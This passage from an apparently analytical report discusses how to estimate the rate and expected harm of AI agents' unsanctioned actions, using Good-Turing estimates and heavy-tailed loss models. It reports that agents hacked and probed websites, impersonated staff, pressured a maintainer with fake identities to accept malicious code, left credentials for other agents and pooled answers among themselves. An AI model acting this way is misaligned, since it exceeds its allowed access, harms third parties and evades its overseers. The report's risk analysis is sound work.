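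AISI's runs influenced one another too. One agent left accounts, files and instructions for using them, which later agents found and used. If the correlation between each pair of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were 0.1, the runs would carry about as much information as eight independent ones, and the 21% figure would be very uncertain.

This also happens outside hacking tests. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents about 18,000 posts on a public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were pooling answers to a web research task, and the investigators believe they were not the same agents that attacked Hugging Face.

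### Actions that nobody listed

A model gives no probability to an action it does not contain. Adding 1 to every count, as some of the Markov models do, helps only with actions that are already on the list. The Good-Turing estimate goes a step further and estimates the total probability of all the kinds of action not yet seen:

P(next action is of a new kind) ≈ N₁ / N

The probability that the next observation is of a new kind is about N₁/N, where N is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once. If the company sorts 1,000 of the build agent's actions into kinds and 12 kinds occur once, that probability is about 1.2%. This is because an action moved to the end of the record would be new there only if its kind occurs nowhere else, which is true of 12 of the 1,000 actions. The estimate is rough, since chance alone could easily have produced 8 or 16 such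 kinds.

The Good-Turing estimate depends on what counts as a kind of action. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions. If an analyst treats each as its own kind, the estimate implies that the next one is certain to be of a new kind. If she sorts them into four kinds with several actions in each, it implies that a new kind is very unlikely. The organisations' own accounts differ in a similar way. AISI had never before observed agents using social engineering on real people. Based on the reasoning behind its own incidents, Anthropic considers them more severe cases of problems it had already described in earlier models.

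Imagining that any observation came last makes sense only if conditions stay the same, so that the order doesn't matter. If the company connects its agent to a shared server for the first time, everything the agent does there will be of a new kind, but the estimate will still be 1.2%. Conditions changed in this way before the incidents. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. The agents had also become more capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol were far above the earlier trend on its index of hacking ability.

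Copying causes a different error. When one agent invents a technique and hundreds of others repeat it, the record contains one kind of action seen hundreds of times, and N₁ doesn't rise. The Good-Turing estimate then implies that little remains to be discovered, even though the technique that spread was itself a discovery. The estimate also doesn't measure how harmful an unseen action would be.

### Why an expected-harm figure is unstable

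Most of the recorded incidents did little damage. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. *US govt sites as targets, evading CAPTCHAs*, in The Indian Express, reports that no attempt on a US government site led to a breach, and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the Hugging Face incident "still the most severe event we've seen". Many small losses and a few large ones suggest a heavy-tailed distribution, though there are too few cases to establish its shape.

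Suppose, for example, that every incident costs at least $10,000, and that the probability of a loss exceeding x times that amount is x^(−1.1). Half of all losses are below $19,000, but the average is $110,000. Half of that average comes from losses above $10 million, which occur in about 1 incident in 2,000. A company with 20 incidents on record has a 1% chance of having had such a loss. If it hasn't, its estimate of the average will typically be too low by half or more.

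The company would also have to estimate the exponent, 1.1 in this example, from the same record. With 20 incidents, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.6. At 1.6, the average loss is $27,000. At 1 or below, the formula has no finite average. Real losses have a ceiling, because a company can lose only so much, but the average then depends on where the analyst sets that ceiling. Expected harm is the average loss multiplied by a rate per run, so it also includes the uncertainty in the rate.

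Recorded losses understate risk because they count near misses as zero. In AISI's most serious case, an agent used fake identities to press an open-source project's maintainer, who refused, to accept malicious code. The recorded loss is zero, but if the maintainer had a one in ten chance of approving the code, and approval would have cost $10 million, the expected loss was $1 million. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

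An incident's outcome and the model's behaviour can also differ in severity. In July, Anthropic judged that the Opus 4.7 incident had the most serious impact, because the model obtained access to several hundred rows of a company's production data. In September, it was most concerned about Mythos 5 because of how the model had reasoned before its malicious package ran on 15 systems. Someone forecasting losses would give more weight to the first incident, while someone forecasting what the next model might do would probably give more weight to the second.

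### What people expected beforehand

AISI had judged the risk of giving agents open internet access acceptable, and acknowledges that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. When the UK government announced AISI's first trends report, it said that no model in the tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. These assessments turned out to be too reassuring, but none was stated as a probability, so we can't score them as forecasts.

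In April, OpenAI published an estimate from its deployment simulation that put serious misbehaviour by GPT-5.5 at 0.01%. The simulation covered employees' ordinary coding work, while the July attack involved other models in a hacking test, so the attack neither confirms nor refutes the estimate. To be tested against the incidents, a forecast would have to specify the model, the conditions, the event and the number of agents.

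In Anthropic's simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The 80% is nearly 19,000 times the July rate per run, which shows how much the conditions matter. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models.

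### Did the tests resemble ordinary use?

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to conduct a cyberattack. It also found that the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three main incidents. AISI notes that the configurations it tested are not commercially available, and that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. This is right about rates, since neither 8% nor 2 in 100,000 applies to a company that asks an agent to repair a build with the safeguards on.

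The events of October weaken the reply somewhat, because two of those conditions were absent. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in which agents tested by the company Trajectory Labs probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff, but did not gain access to private data. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, the safeguards built into the model's interface were on, and the agents had not been told to attack anything. Their task was to find the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, under repeated instructions never to give up. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not verified this.

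On 20 October about 40 agents began probing the site. In three hours they sent 36,411 requests to a decoy that Epoch had set up and 487 messages to Epoch's staff. The requests came from a few dozen agents with the same instructions, so they should not be counted as separate failures. It is unclear how many agents could have misbehaved. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* puts the number in the test at 80. If all 80 were running that day, about half of them probed the site, but if they were spread over several days, the share of that day's agents could have been close to 100%. Trajectory Labs moved the tests to a copy of the site, but agents reached the real one again on 23 October. Trajectory Labs suspended all such tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*.

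An impossible task with orders never to stop is still an unusual test. But it is closer to the build agent's work than a hacking exercise is, since some builds can't be repaired and programmers do tell agents to keep trying.

In several smaller incidents, nobody instructed the agents to attack anything or deliberately gave them an impossible task. The Associated Press reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website, which marked it as spam. Willison (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US government form. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents looking for public data made two crude, unsuccessful attempts to hack government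 sites.

These cases show that unrequested actions also happen outside hacking tests. They don't give a rate, which would require the number of similar tasks that agents completed without incident. The company could start collecting that number for its build agent by logging every run in which a repair proved impossible and a credential was within reach, whether or not the agent used it.
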